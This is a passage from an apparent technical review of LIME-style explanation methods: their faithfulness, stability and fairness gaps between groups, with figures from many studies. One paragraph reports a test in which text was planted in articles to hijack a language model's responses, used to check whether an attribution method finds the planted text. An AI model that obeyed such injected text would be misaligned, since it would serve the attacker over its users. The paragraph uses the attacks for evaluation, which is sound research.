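Cohen-Wang and colleagues also deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the surrogate correctly ranked the effects of these deletions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, known as the linear datamodeling score, was high for sentences. It was lower when they used words as features on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic. They suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do.

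Later work confirms the result for sentences but shows that different methods can do best on the two kinds of test. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score on both Llama-3-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B. But *AttriBoT* (2024), a fast approximation of leave-one-out, did best when only the top sentence was removed. This is unsurprising, because leave-one-out ranks sentences by the effect of removing each one, which is what that test measures.

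### What a linear surrogate misses

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME with a surrogate that can include interactions between features. Its example is "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, so a linear surrogate gives positive weights to both "never" and "fails". But removing both words would probably leave the prediction positive. An explanation could therefore be right that each word matters and still fail a test that removes them together.

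The study used a sentiment classifier and a small Llama model from 2024, and measured R-squared on 10,000 random maskings of each input. The table gives averages for the shortest and longest inputs in each dataset.

| Data | Features per input | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
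| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Each explanation used about 16,000 to 43,000 model calls, so sampling noise cannot account for much of LIME's shortfall. LIME's weighting isn't the main reason either. Kang and colleagues also fitted a linear surrogate with equal weights, which matches the way they drew their test inputs, and its R-squared was within 0.02 of LIME's in 16 of the 17 groups of inputs. Most of the gap is therefore bias from the linear form. LIME's fit declined with input length on film reviews but improved with length on the other two datasets.

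These figures seem to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found linear surrogates faithful on HotpotQA, also with sentences as features. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because the linear datamodeling score depends only on the order of the effects. A surrogate can score well on it while misjudging their size, which lowers R-squared. The studies also used different models, and Kang and colleagues replaced sentences with a marker for an unknown word, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defends the linear assumption by citing high linear datamodeling scores. Those scores support using the surrogate to rank deletions but not to predict how large their effects will be.

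SPEX requires too many model calls for most users. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. The paper compared this method with a linear surrogate fitted by lasso on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Each input took between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls, where $n$ is the number of features, or about 4,100 to 16,400 calls for a 256-word review. As the number of calls rose, the linear surrogate's fit levelled off, while ProxySPEX's kept improving.

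In the removal test, the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the model's output by over 20% more than those the linear surrogate selected. The linear surrogate's features therefore had up to about five-sixths of the effect of ProxySPEX's, a much smaller loss than its R-squared might suggest. This is probably in part because smaller subsets of an important interaction tend to be important too. On film reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that this was true of over 80% of the next-smaller subsets. So when two words matter together, each tends to have some effect of its own, which a linear surrogate can detect. It would miss an XOR interaction, however, because neither feature has an effect of its own.

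Repeated information causes a different problem, as in the "food" review. If two sentences in an article both contain the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while a linear surrogate gives both a positive weight. A test that removes only the top sentence would record no change and make the surrogate's explanation look worthless, even though it identified the right sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate's predictions to be less reliable in such cases and advise users to check them against a few deletions not used to fit the surrogate.

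Newer methods still use linear surrogates. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to the sentences of a prompt, with a kernel width of 0.25 and at most 1,000 altered prompts. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses ContextCite to trace statements through long conversations with AI agents. Each attribution takes 64 passes over the conversation, while attention-based methods need one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how many calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect with a guarantee, provided the model is sufficiently stable.

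### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they run the model on unnatural inputs. A prediction may change because important information is missing, or because the model was not trained on anything like a photograph with grey holes. In the Madagascar audit, some features were categories encoded as numbers, and the average of those numbers may not correspond to any real category. LIME's own perturbed samples are often just as unnatural, so an explanation could pass a removal test by describing how the model behaves on such inputs.

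A random baseline helps because random removals also produce strange inputs, but removing the top features may leave a stranger input than removing the same number at random. Scores also depend on what replaces the removed features. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on one e-SNLI task fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a mask marker replaced the removed words. LIME and the SHAP methods still did better than leave-one-out and random rankings, so the comparison between methods seems more reliable than the scores themselves.

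The best-known alternative is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Sarpong and Commey describe a counterpart, keep and retrain, in which the new model is trained on only the top-ranked features and should still learn the task. They consider retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

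But the retrained model differs from the one the explanation describes, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. If a lender's data contain both postcode and district, the original model might use only postcode. A model retrained without postcode could learn to use district instead and be just as accurate. The test would suggest that postcode was unimportant, even though LIME was right that the original model relied on it.

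*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an image test in which, for three methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The test did not include LIME. Such results are hard to interpret because the methods may have ranked the pixels badly, or the remaining pixels may have contained enough of the same information for a new model to learn from.

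A retrained model can also identify the class from the shape of the removed region, such as a dog-shaped hole in every dog photograph. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a remedy called ROAD, which fills in the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. ROAD relies on properties of images and does not carry over to text or tables. Generative models can produce more realistic replacements, but *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that the tester then loses precise control over what has been removed.

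The amount of computation ROAR requires also makes it hard to apply to LIME. ROAR needs an explanation for every training example, and LIME uses 1,000 perturbed samples per image by default, so a training set of 50,000 images would require 50 million model calls before any retraining began.

The objection is weaker when the features are whole sentences, because a prompt with some sentences deleted is still ordinary text. It is stronger for the DROP and film-review results of Kang and colleagues, who replaced about half the words in a typical test input with markers. Some of the interactions that LIME missed in those tests may occur only in garbled text.

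### Averages and individual explanations

Nearly all of these results are averages, so they give at most a loose limit on how many explanations fail. On the neural network in the Madagascar audit, replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by an average of 1.6% over 30 instances, so at most two of the 30 predictions could have changed by more than 20%. But a small change is a failure only if LIME overlooked more important features, and some instances may not have had any.

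Removing SHAP's top three features changed the prediction by an average of 14.5 percentage points more than removing LIME's. If no prediction changed by more than 100%, SHAP must have found more influential features than LIME for at least five of the 30 instances. The number could be as high as 30, so the audit doesn't show whether LIME's failure is widespread or confined to about a sixth of the cases.

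Cohen-Wang and colleagues do count individual explanations. They inserted text into articles to hijack the language model's response and checked whether ContextCite ranked that text first. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% for a set of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for attacks generated by an optimisation algorithm. These are easy cases, since a single passage usually has a large effect on the response, and we can infer little from them about explanations of ordinary answers.

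Some of the recorded misses may not be errors. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the planted text. The test counted this as a failure, but the model also refused when the planted text was absent.

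## Repeated runs, changed settings and rival methods

A user with no correct explanation to check against can still compare explanations with each other. If one run of LIME shows that income raised an applicant's score and another shows that it lowered the score, at least one of them has the direction wrong.

Counting such conflicts gives a minimum error rate. If two sets of explanations disagree on the sign of 20% of their coefficients, at least one sign in each conflicting pair is wrong, so at least 10% of the signs across the two sets are wrong. Similarly, if two lists of the top five features have only two features in common, they contain at least three wrong entries between them, whichever five features are correct.

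This is only a minimum, because explanations that agree may all be wrong. It also assumes that both explanations answer the same question and that there is only one right answer. If two features matter equally, two lists can rank them in different orders and both be correct.

### Rerunning LIME on the same prediction

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the random draw of perturbed samples, the user's settings, and variation between instances in how credible LIME makes the model look. To study the random draw, they ran LIME 100 times on the same instance and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three.

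LIME's consistency across runs depended on the data. Different runs picked different features on synthetic data, but on one newsgroup post LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. It consistently chose the same five features for both, including race and age.

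Zhang and colleagues consider the COMPAS explanations trustworthy because they varied little between runs and named the same features for both defendants. Neither reason is strong, because agreement between runs rules out sampling noise but not bias, and both defendants would also get the same features if the neighbourhood were too wide for the explanation to be specific to either one.

The differences between instances may come from the classifier rather than from LIME. For a second newsgroup post, only one of the words LIME chose, "information", was relevant to the topic. This explanation may have been accurate, since a classifier that is 92% accurate can still rely on irrelevant words for some posts.

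In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) compared the feature lists from different runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives averages over 20 runs. LIME used 1,000 perturbed samples per run. S-LIME is a fix for LIME, described below.

| Model and instance | LIME, top 1 | LIME, top 3 | LIME, top 5 | S-LIME, top 5 |
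|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

An average of 0.18 means that two lists for the second sepsis patient shared at most about 1.5 of their five features. If there is a single correct list, at least a third of the features that LIME named for this patient were wrong. But sampling noise was bound to be severe, because the sepsis network takes 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time) and 1,000 samples is a fifth of the software's default for tables.

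The breast cancer result is less worrying than it looks from the 0.61, because the runs always chose the same top two features, though they often disagreed about which came first. The table covers one tumour and two patients, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

### Changing the neighbourhood

Drawing more samples does not help if the neighbourhood is unsuitable. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which a tree uses three features to split the space into six regions, and a different set of features determines the label in each region. With default settings, LIME mostly selected the tree's splitting features. When they cut the spread of the samples to a tenth for an instance in one region, LIME selected the three features that determined the label there.

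This is suggestive, but the printed labelling rule can't be quite the one used. It would give every point the label 1, because it only requires a sum of non-negative features to be at least zero. LIME also explained forests trained on the data, and these may not have learned the intended rule.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, avoid the second problem by having LIME explain a formula directly:

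$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

The six features are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $X_5$ has no effect. When an instance has a negative $X_6$, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ enter the calculation. Amoukou and Brunel excluded $X_6$ and checked whether LIME's top two features were the two in use. On average, 53% of its choices were correct, compared with the 50% expected from choosing two of the first four features at random. On two more complicated models of the same kind, LIME scored 43% and 44%.

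In a very wide neighbourhood, half the perturbed samples have a negative $X_6$ and half a positive one, so each of the first four features affects the output in half the samples. A linear regression over all the samples gives each of these features a slope of 0.5, whereas the true slopes close to the instance are 1, 1, 0 and 0. LIME therefore cannot tell the features in use from the others, and more samples would only bring all four slopes closer to 0.5. The proofs discussed earlier show that the default neighbourhood for tables is nearly this wide.

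Amoukou and Brunel also argue that LIME can credit features that have no influence on the model at all. This claim is much less well supported than the claim that LIME credits features the model uses only for other inputs. Their evidence is a plot showing non-zero LIME coefficients for $X_1$ and $X_3$ in a version of the model where, according to the printed formula, neither feature ever has any effect. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficient of such a feature tends to zero, so the plot must show either sampling noise or a model with different numbers from those printed.

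They also tested LIME on a random forest trained on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers by 20 features. They computed LIME's coefficients for the held-out borrowers at two kernel widths, one half as large as the other, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. They call this a slight modification, though halving the width is a substantial change. Still, a user has no obvious reason to prefer either width.

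If the question is whether a feature raises or lowers the score near this borrower, the earlier argument applies, and at least 10% of the signs are wrong at one of the two widths. But some of the reversals could be sampling noise. A coefficient whose limit is zero is equally likely to be positive or negative, so two runs give it opposite signs half the time. If 40% of the coefficients were of this kind, noise alone would produce the full 20% of reversals. Running LIME twice at the same width would have shown how many reversals came from noise, but Amoukou and Brunel don't report such a comparison.

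### Two nearly identical inputs

Explanations can also conflict across similar instances. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched a small region around each input $x$ for the neighbour $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of importances for $x$. A large value means that a small change of input can cause a large change in the explanation.

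LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network on the same data. Adding faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed a network's predicted probability but dramatically changed LIME's explanation. All the methods in the digit test reacted to small perturbations, and LIME reacted the most.

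The search finds the worst neighbour, so its results don't describe a typical one. The ratio also mixes sensitivity to the input with sampling noise. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.05, noise of that size alone gives a ratio of 5 for inputs that are 0.01 apart. Sampling noise doesn't inflate the ratio for a method with no random draw, such as a plain gradient.

Some of the variation may come from the model being explained. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a link between the smoothness of a model and the stability of its explanations, and conclude that locally smooth models lend themselves to stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, the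 explanation can change between two inputs by at most the distance between them times $M/2\sigma$, where $M$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples.

Halving the spread doubles this limit, so a user who narrows the neighbourhood to make explanations more local may find that they differ more between similar instances. The guarantee does not apply to LIME's default treatment of tabular data, where an explanation can change abruptly when a feature's value crosses the edge of a bin.

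Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model isn't. Their example is an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, to a different extent in each picture. Someone debugging the classifier needs to know about the noise, even if including it makes the explanations erratic. They argue that an explanation for someone who wants to understand what the pictures have in common should leave the noise out, and may need to be more stable than the model. Only the debugging aim matches faithfulness in the sense used here, so LIME's instability counts against it only where it exceeds the model's instability.

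### Perturbed samples and real data

The choice of neighbourhood also determines how realistic the perturbed samples are. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) used newsgroup posts and photographs, the two kinds of data in the original LIME paper. For each of 717 test posts, they used a statistical test to check whether the perturbed samples came from the same distribution as the most similar real posts in the training data.

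| Number of texts compared | Posts where the texts differed significantly | Posts where the model's outputs differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 71.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

For photographs, they compared the perturbed samples with random training images of the predicted class. Both tests showed a significant difference for all 188 images in the tables, even with only 50 samples.

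A 100% rejection rate is almost inevitable in these tests and doesn't imply that 100% of the explanations are wrong. LIME's perturbed texts are all fragments of one post, and no newsgroup contains two hundred fragments of the same message. A test with enough samples will detect that difference however small its practical effect, which is why the percentages rise with the number of texts.

The difference in outputs matters more, because LIME fits its surrogate to those outputs. Rahnama and Boström found that the surrogate matched the model less well when this difference was larger, but only in some cases. They suggest drawing the samples from real training instances near the one being explained. The samples would then be realistic, but real posts differ in many words at once, so it would be harder to tell what any single word contributed.

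### What the repaired versions change

Researchers have proposed many stabilised versions of LIME. Some change the value that the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, and others do not. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that such a limit exists for text, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves the same for images. A version that does not change the limit can remove sampling noise but not bias.

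| Version | What it changes | Effect on sampling noise | Effect on the limiting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | number of perturbed samples | reduces it | none |
| GLIME-Binomial | how LIME draws the samples | reduces it | none |
| GLIME-Gauss | the neighbourhood | reduces it | changes it |
| OptiLIME | kernel width | depends on the width chosen | changes it |
| DLIME | uses training data in place of random samples | removes it | replaces it |

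S-LIME works on the step in which LIME selects features. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. If the two leading candidates are close, a new random draw could reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues test whether the gap between them is statistically significant, and if it isn't, they increase the number of samples from $n$ to

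$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the threshold for significance and $Z_p$ is the score that the current gap achieves. If 1,000 samples give a score of 0.84 and the threshold is 1.64, S-LIME starts again with about 3,800.

The improvement in the earlier table is large, but for the sepsis network S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, a hundred times as many as LIME. On the breast cancer data, two features were nearly tied for fifth position and continued to alternate even with S-LIME. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they address only the random draw and leave the other two sources of uncertainty to the user.

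The S-LIME paper describes BayesLIME, from 2020, as a Bayesian counterpart to S-LIME. BayesLIME aims to measure an explanation's uncertainty, while S-LIME tries to reduce it. Measuring uncertainty helps a user who would otherwise see a single number. But if an interval around a coefficient reflects only the random draw, it shrinks around LIME's limiting value as samples accumulate, and can become very narrow while still excluding the right answer.

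*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes the instability to a different cause, the very small weights given to images with missing patches. Its analysis weights an image with $m$ missing patches by $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$. At a kernel width of $\sigma = 0.25$, an image missing one patch gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and one missing ten gets about $10^{-70}$. The ridge penalty in LIME's regression then outweighs the data and pulls every coefficient towards zero, which makes the ranking of the patches random.

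On 100 ImageNet photographs, the top-20 patch lists from different LIME runs at this width had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. If each image has one correct top 20, at least a fifth of the listed patches were wrong.

Tan and colleagues treat a kernel width of 0.25 as LIME's default, but the lime software's default distance between images is cosine distance. With that distance and width, an image that has lost half its patches gets a weight of about 0.5, so users who keep the default distance should not see such extreme weights.

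GLIME-Binomial builds these weights into the sampling, so it mostly draws lightly altered images and counts them all equally. Tan and colleagues prove that it approaches the same limiting value as LIME but needs far fewer samples, so it has the same bias. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the input instead of greying out patches. This changes the limiting value and removes the dependence on the colour LIME uses to represent a missing patch. Whether the new value is less biased depends on the user's question, because adding slight noise to a patch is not the same as removing it.

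OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. According to Zhou and colleagues, it does not improve stability at any given width. DLIME avoids randomness by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the surrogate to real rows near the instance, so every run gives the same explanation. But there may be few real rows nearby, and Tan and colleagues warn that the explanation may then not be a good local approximation.

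### Perfect stability without accuracy

A method that gave every feature the same weight every time would be perfectly stable. GLIME-Binomial may have come close to this in its own experiments. Its published formula keeps each patch in a sample with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, so at a width $\sigma$ of 0.25, the chance that a given patch is missing is about one in nine million. For an image with 40 patches, 400 samples would almost always be 400 copies of the original photograph.

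A regression on identical images cannot show which patch matters. With a ridge penalty, it would divide the score equally among all patches, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would then produce the same top 20 in every run. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial was stable at this width with only 200 to 400 samples, as it would be if the images were identical. But they also report better fits for GLIME than for LIME, which identical images can't explain, so the experiment may not have followed the formula exactly. Either way, the stability score alone could not have revealed the problem.

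Zhou and colleagues' test on a known formula has a similar gap. Their function is

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.05)^2 + 5.2x_4 + 5x_5$$

and they explain its value at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). S-LIME gave the same ranking in all 20 runs. The paper gives the expected order as $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4, x_5$, but at this point the slope for $x_2$ is 11.3 and the slope for $x_1$ is 10.9, so $x_2$ should come before $x_1$. Since the reported scores measure only agreement between runs, they would be equally perfect whichever of the two S-LIME put second.

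An explanation method can be more accurate than its rivals but less stable. In the benchmark discussed earlier, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found LIME the most accurate of three methods by cosine and Euclidean similarity, but it also appeared to be the least stable. A user who chose the most stable method would have rejected the one that was most accurate on those measures.

Stability is still worth checking. If two runs on the same instance disagree about a feature the user cares about, at least one is wrong, and a larger sample is an easy remedy. Once the runs agree, more runs won't show whether they are biased.

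### Different methods, different questions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were often inconsistent with each other on the neural network in their two-dimensional example. The two methods estimate different quantities, so they can disagree without either being wrong. This differs from a conflict between two runs of the same method with the same settings.

Tan and colleagues show that LIME, KernelSHAP and two gradient methods fit into a single framework. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, is a regression on those copies, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they alter the input and how much weight they give each alteration.

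Amoukou and Brunel's formula illustrates the consequences. For an instance with $X_6 = -0.5$ and the values below for the first four features, the model returns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Linear surrogate over all samples | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| $X_2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| $X_3$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| $X_4$ | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
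| $X_6$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |

The gradient correctly describes what a very small change to each feature would do. The surrogate's slopes are correct averages over the whole range of inputs. The Shapley values add up to 0.6, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction of zero. They give $X_3$ some credit because the calculation includes cases in which $X_6$ is not yet fixed, and the model uses $X_3$ in half of those.

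The columns are all arithmetically correct, but they disagree about whether $X_3$ matters and whether $X_1$ matters more than $X_3$. So for this model, it is correct to reply that the methods answer different questions. That reply doesn't excuse conflicts caused by sampling noise, and it helps users only if they know which question each method answers. The gradient shows which of the first four features this prediction used, but it doesn't show that $X_6$ decides which pair of features the model uses. Changing $X_6$ from −0.5 to 0.5 would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.3.

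The example also casts doubt on Amoukou and Brunel's finding that only 41% of the top two features by Shapley value were the ones in use, compared with 53% for LIME. By their definition, a feature in use gets three quarters of its value and one of the other pair gets a quarter, so exact Shapley values should be right about 80% of the time. The LIME figure is more believable because it is close to what a wide neighbourhood would produce.

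Agreement between rival methods does not prove accuracy either. In the table, the surrogate and the Shapley values both credit $X_3$, although changing $X_3$ to any other value would leave this prediction at exactly 0.6.

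## Which predictions and which people get the worse explanations

An overall error rate doesn't show whether LIME's bad explanations are scattered or concentrated. Suppose a lender explains 1,000 decisions and 100 of the explanations are bad. The lender might accept a rate of 10%, but the applicants could fall into two groups:

| Group | Explanations | Bad explanations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 45 | 5% |
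| Smaller group | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

An applicant in the smaller group is 11 times as likely to get a bad explanation as one in the larger group. The overall rate is 10%, but it would also be 10% if both groups had that rate, so the lender can find this difference only by calculating each group's rate separately.

The gap between the two groups is 50 percentage points. Some researchers report how far the worst group falls short of the average, which here is 45 points. With two groups, that shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the data, so it is small when the larger group gets the worse explanations. If the two groups' rates were swapped, half of all explanations would be bad, but the larger group would be only 5 points worse than average.

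### Surrogates that disagree with the model

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured both quantities for LIME on four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, without giving either model the person's sex or race. They counted a surrogate as right if its score for the instance was on the same side of 0.5 as the model's.

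The table also gives the average fit, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the surrogates give a higher score to a randomly chosen person the model labels positive than to a randomly chosen one it labels negative.

| Prediction | Groups | Model | Average fit (AUROC) | Worst group's shortfall in agreement (points) | Average gap in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | sex | logistic regression | 99.9% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
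| Income over $50,000 | sex | neural network | 95.7% | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (5 groups) | logistic regression | 100.0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (5 groups) | neural network | 93.5% | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | logistic regression | 84.2% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | neural network | 92.6% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | race (2 groups) | logistic regression | 100.0% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
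| Reoffending | race (2 groups) | neural network | 99.0% | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The large gaps occur only for neural networks on two of the datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that gaps tend to be smaller for logistic regression because its form is closer to a linear surrogate's.

On the income network, the surrogates' agreement with the network differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. Agreement cannot exceed 100%, so the surrogates must have put at least a fifth of one sex on the wrong side of the threshold. That group's agreement was below the overall average by a third of the gap, so the other group made up a third of the data. Women make up roughly that proportion of this dataset, so the group with the worse explanations was men. They were the majority, yet the average fit of 95.7% did little to reveal the problem.

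The smallest gaps may be due to chance. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the gaps on all four datasets are statistically significant, but they measure each gap as an absolute difference, which cannot be negative. If five runs all produce a positive number, a one-sided Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.03 even if the differences are due to chance. The intensive-care test set had about 2,100 patients. If the surrogates agreed with the network on 95% of them, a chance difference of one percentage point between men and women would not be unusual.

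### Equal errors with unequal consequences

Agreement between the surrogates and the model depends on where a group's scores lie as well as on how large the surrogates' errors are. If surrogates overstate every score by 0.1, they put a person on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold only when the model's score is between 0.4 and 0.5. If 25% of men and 5% of women have scores in that range, agreement is 75% for men and 95% for women, even though the errors are the same size for both groups.

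This may explain much of the gap on the income data. The surrogates' average error, with overstatements and understatements cancelling out, differed by only 0.8 points between men and women. Large errors in both directions would also cancel, so this small difference isn't proof.

The bar-exam results support this. About 95% of the students passed, so Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the outcomes in the network's training data. The average gap was 12.2 points with rebalancing and 2.9 without it. They note that models trained on the original data predict failure for fewer than 1% of students. A surrogate can then agree with nearly every prediction regardless of its coefficients.

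The average error matters in its own right to someone checking a model for discrimination. Let $\epsilon$ be the surrogate's score minus the model's, and let bars denote averages within a group. Then

$$(\bar g_{\text{men}} - \bar g_{\text{women}}) - (\bar f_{\text{men}} - \bar f_{\text{women}}) = \bar\epsilon_{\text{men}} - \bar\epsilon_{\text{women}}$$

where $g$ is the surrogate's score and $f$ the model's. The surrogates therefore misstated the difference between men's and women's average scores on the income network by only 0.8 points. An auditor comparing group averages would have been fairly safe, while at least a fifth of the men would have received an explanation whose score implied the opposite prediction.

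Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap between groups for SHAP when it could use every feature. This is only weak evidence for SHAP, because its attributions add up to the model's score even when they give weight to the wrong features.

### Gaps in the features named

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked at the features themselves, comparing men with women on German Credit and a student performance dataset, and racial groups on COMPAS. For each dataset they explained a logistic regression and a neural network with six methods, including LIME and SHAP.

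One of their tests adds slight noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five. If the model's output changes a lot, the explanation is missing something important. They also checked whether the top five matched the largest weights of the logistic regression, how much explanations varied between runs and between similar inputs, and how many features received a noticeable weight.

LIME differed significantly between groups in only 3 of 27 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. All three involved logistic regression, the opposite of what Balagopalan and colleagues found. One difference was in the number of features, which may correctly reflect how the model treats the two groups. Another was in how much the explanations varied between runs on German Credit, but they varied very little for either group. Only the third, in the noise test on German Credit, suggests that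 LIME missed more of what mattered for one sex.

These results don't establish that LIME serves the groups equally well. Each comparison used five trials, so the statistical test could detect a difference only if the two groups' averages barely overlapped. The German Credit test set also had only 200 people. In the noise test, Dai and colleagues observed wider gaps for neural networks even where the gaps were not significant, but those results also varied more between trials.

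SHAP differed significantly in 8 of the 27 comparisons, more than LIME did. So SHAP can look perfectly even-handed when researchers check its total, but worse than LIME when they check its features. Checking the features is more relevant to a user who reads the list of them.

### What can produce a gap

Neither study isolated a cause. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate one by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and changing one property of the data at a time. They trained models on the data, explained the predictions with LIME, and compared agreement between the groups. The table gives the largest gap for a neural network under each condition.

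| Condition | Largest gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|
| One group is scarce in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| Part of one group's range is missing from the training data | 4.5 |
| A feature affects the two groups differently | 27.6 |

Data scarcity had little effect on the gap in explanation quality between groups, although it was the most obvious possible cause. The largest gap came from an interaction between group and feature, and the gap grew with the strength of the interaction. In the strongest version, an increase in the feature makes a positive outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, where its effect is three times as strong. LIME's bias on interactions can therefore make its explanations much worse for one group than for another.

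The gap of 27.6 points was for a network that did not receive group membership as an input. With that input, the gap was 5.9 points. A likely reason is that the network without it could still infer the group from the other two features, and then had to reverse one feature's effect depending on a combination of both, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. In such a case, a lender that removes sex from its model to make decisions fairer might make the explanations less equal. Logistic regression cannot learn such a reversal from the same inputs, and its gap stayed below 0.6 points at this level of interaction.

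The pattern did not hold when Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on real data, the income data used by Balagopalan and colleagues, in which working hours were related to income differently for men and women. The gap was 7.8 points for a network that received gender and 6.7 for one that did not, whereas in the simulation the network that received gender had the smaller gap. Leaving out nationality also reduced the gap, from 8.3 points to 7.0, although leaving out a relevant feature had increased it in the simulation. The simulations therefore show possible causes of a gap but don't establish which of them, if any, caused the gap in the income data.

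The size of the gap also varies between studies of the same dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues had found a gap of 20.6 points on the income data. The two studies used different networks, and Mhasawade and colleagues switched off LIME's binning and drew 1,000 perturbed samples per explanation, compared with 5,000 in the earlier study. In both studies, men had the worse explanations, and the networks' predictions were also 11 to 13 points less accurate for men.

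### Attempts to close the gaps

Giving the groups equal weight in the training data had mixed results. When Balagopalan and colleagues did this before training the networks, the bar-exam gap fell from 12.2 points to 6.7, but the income gap fell only from 20.6 to 19.1.

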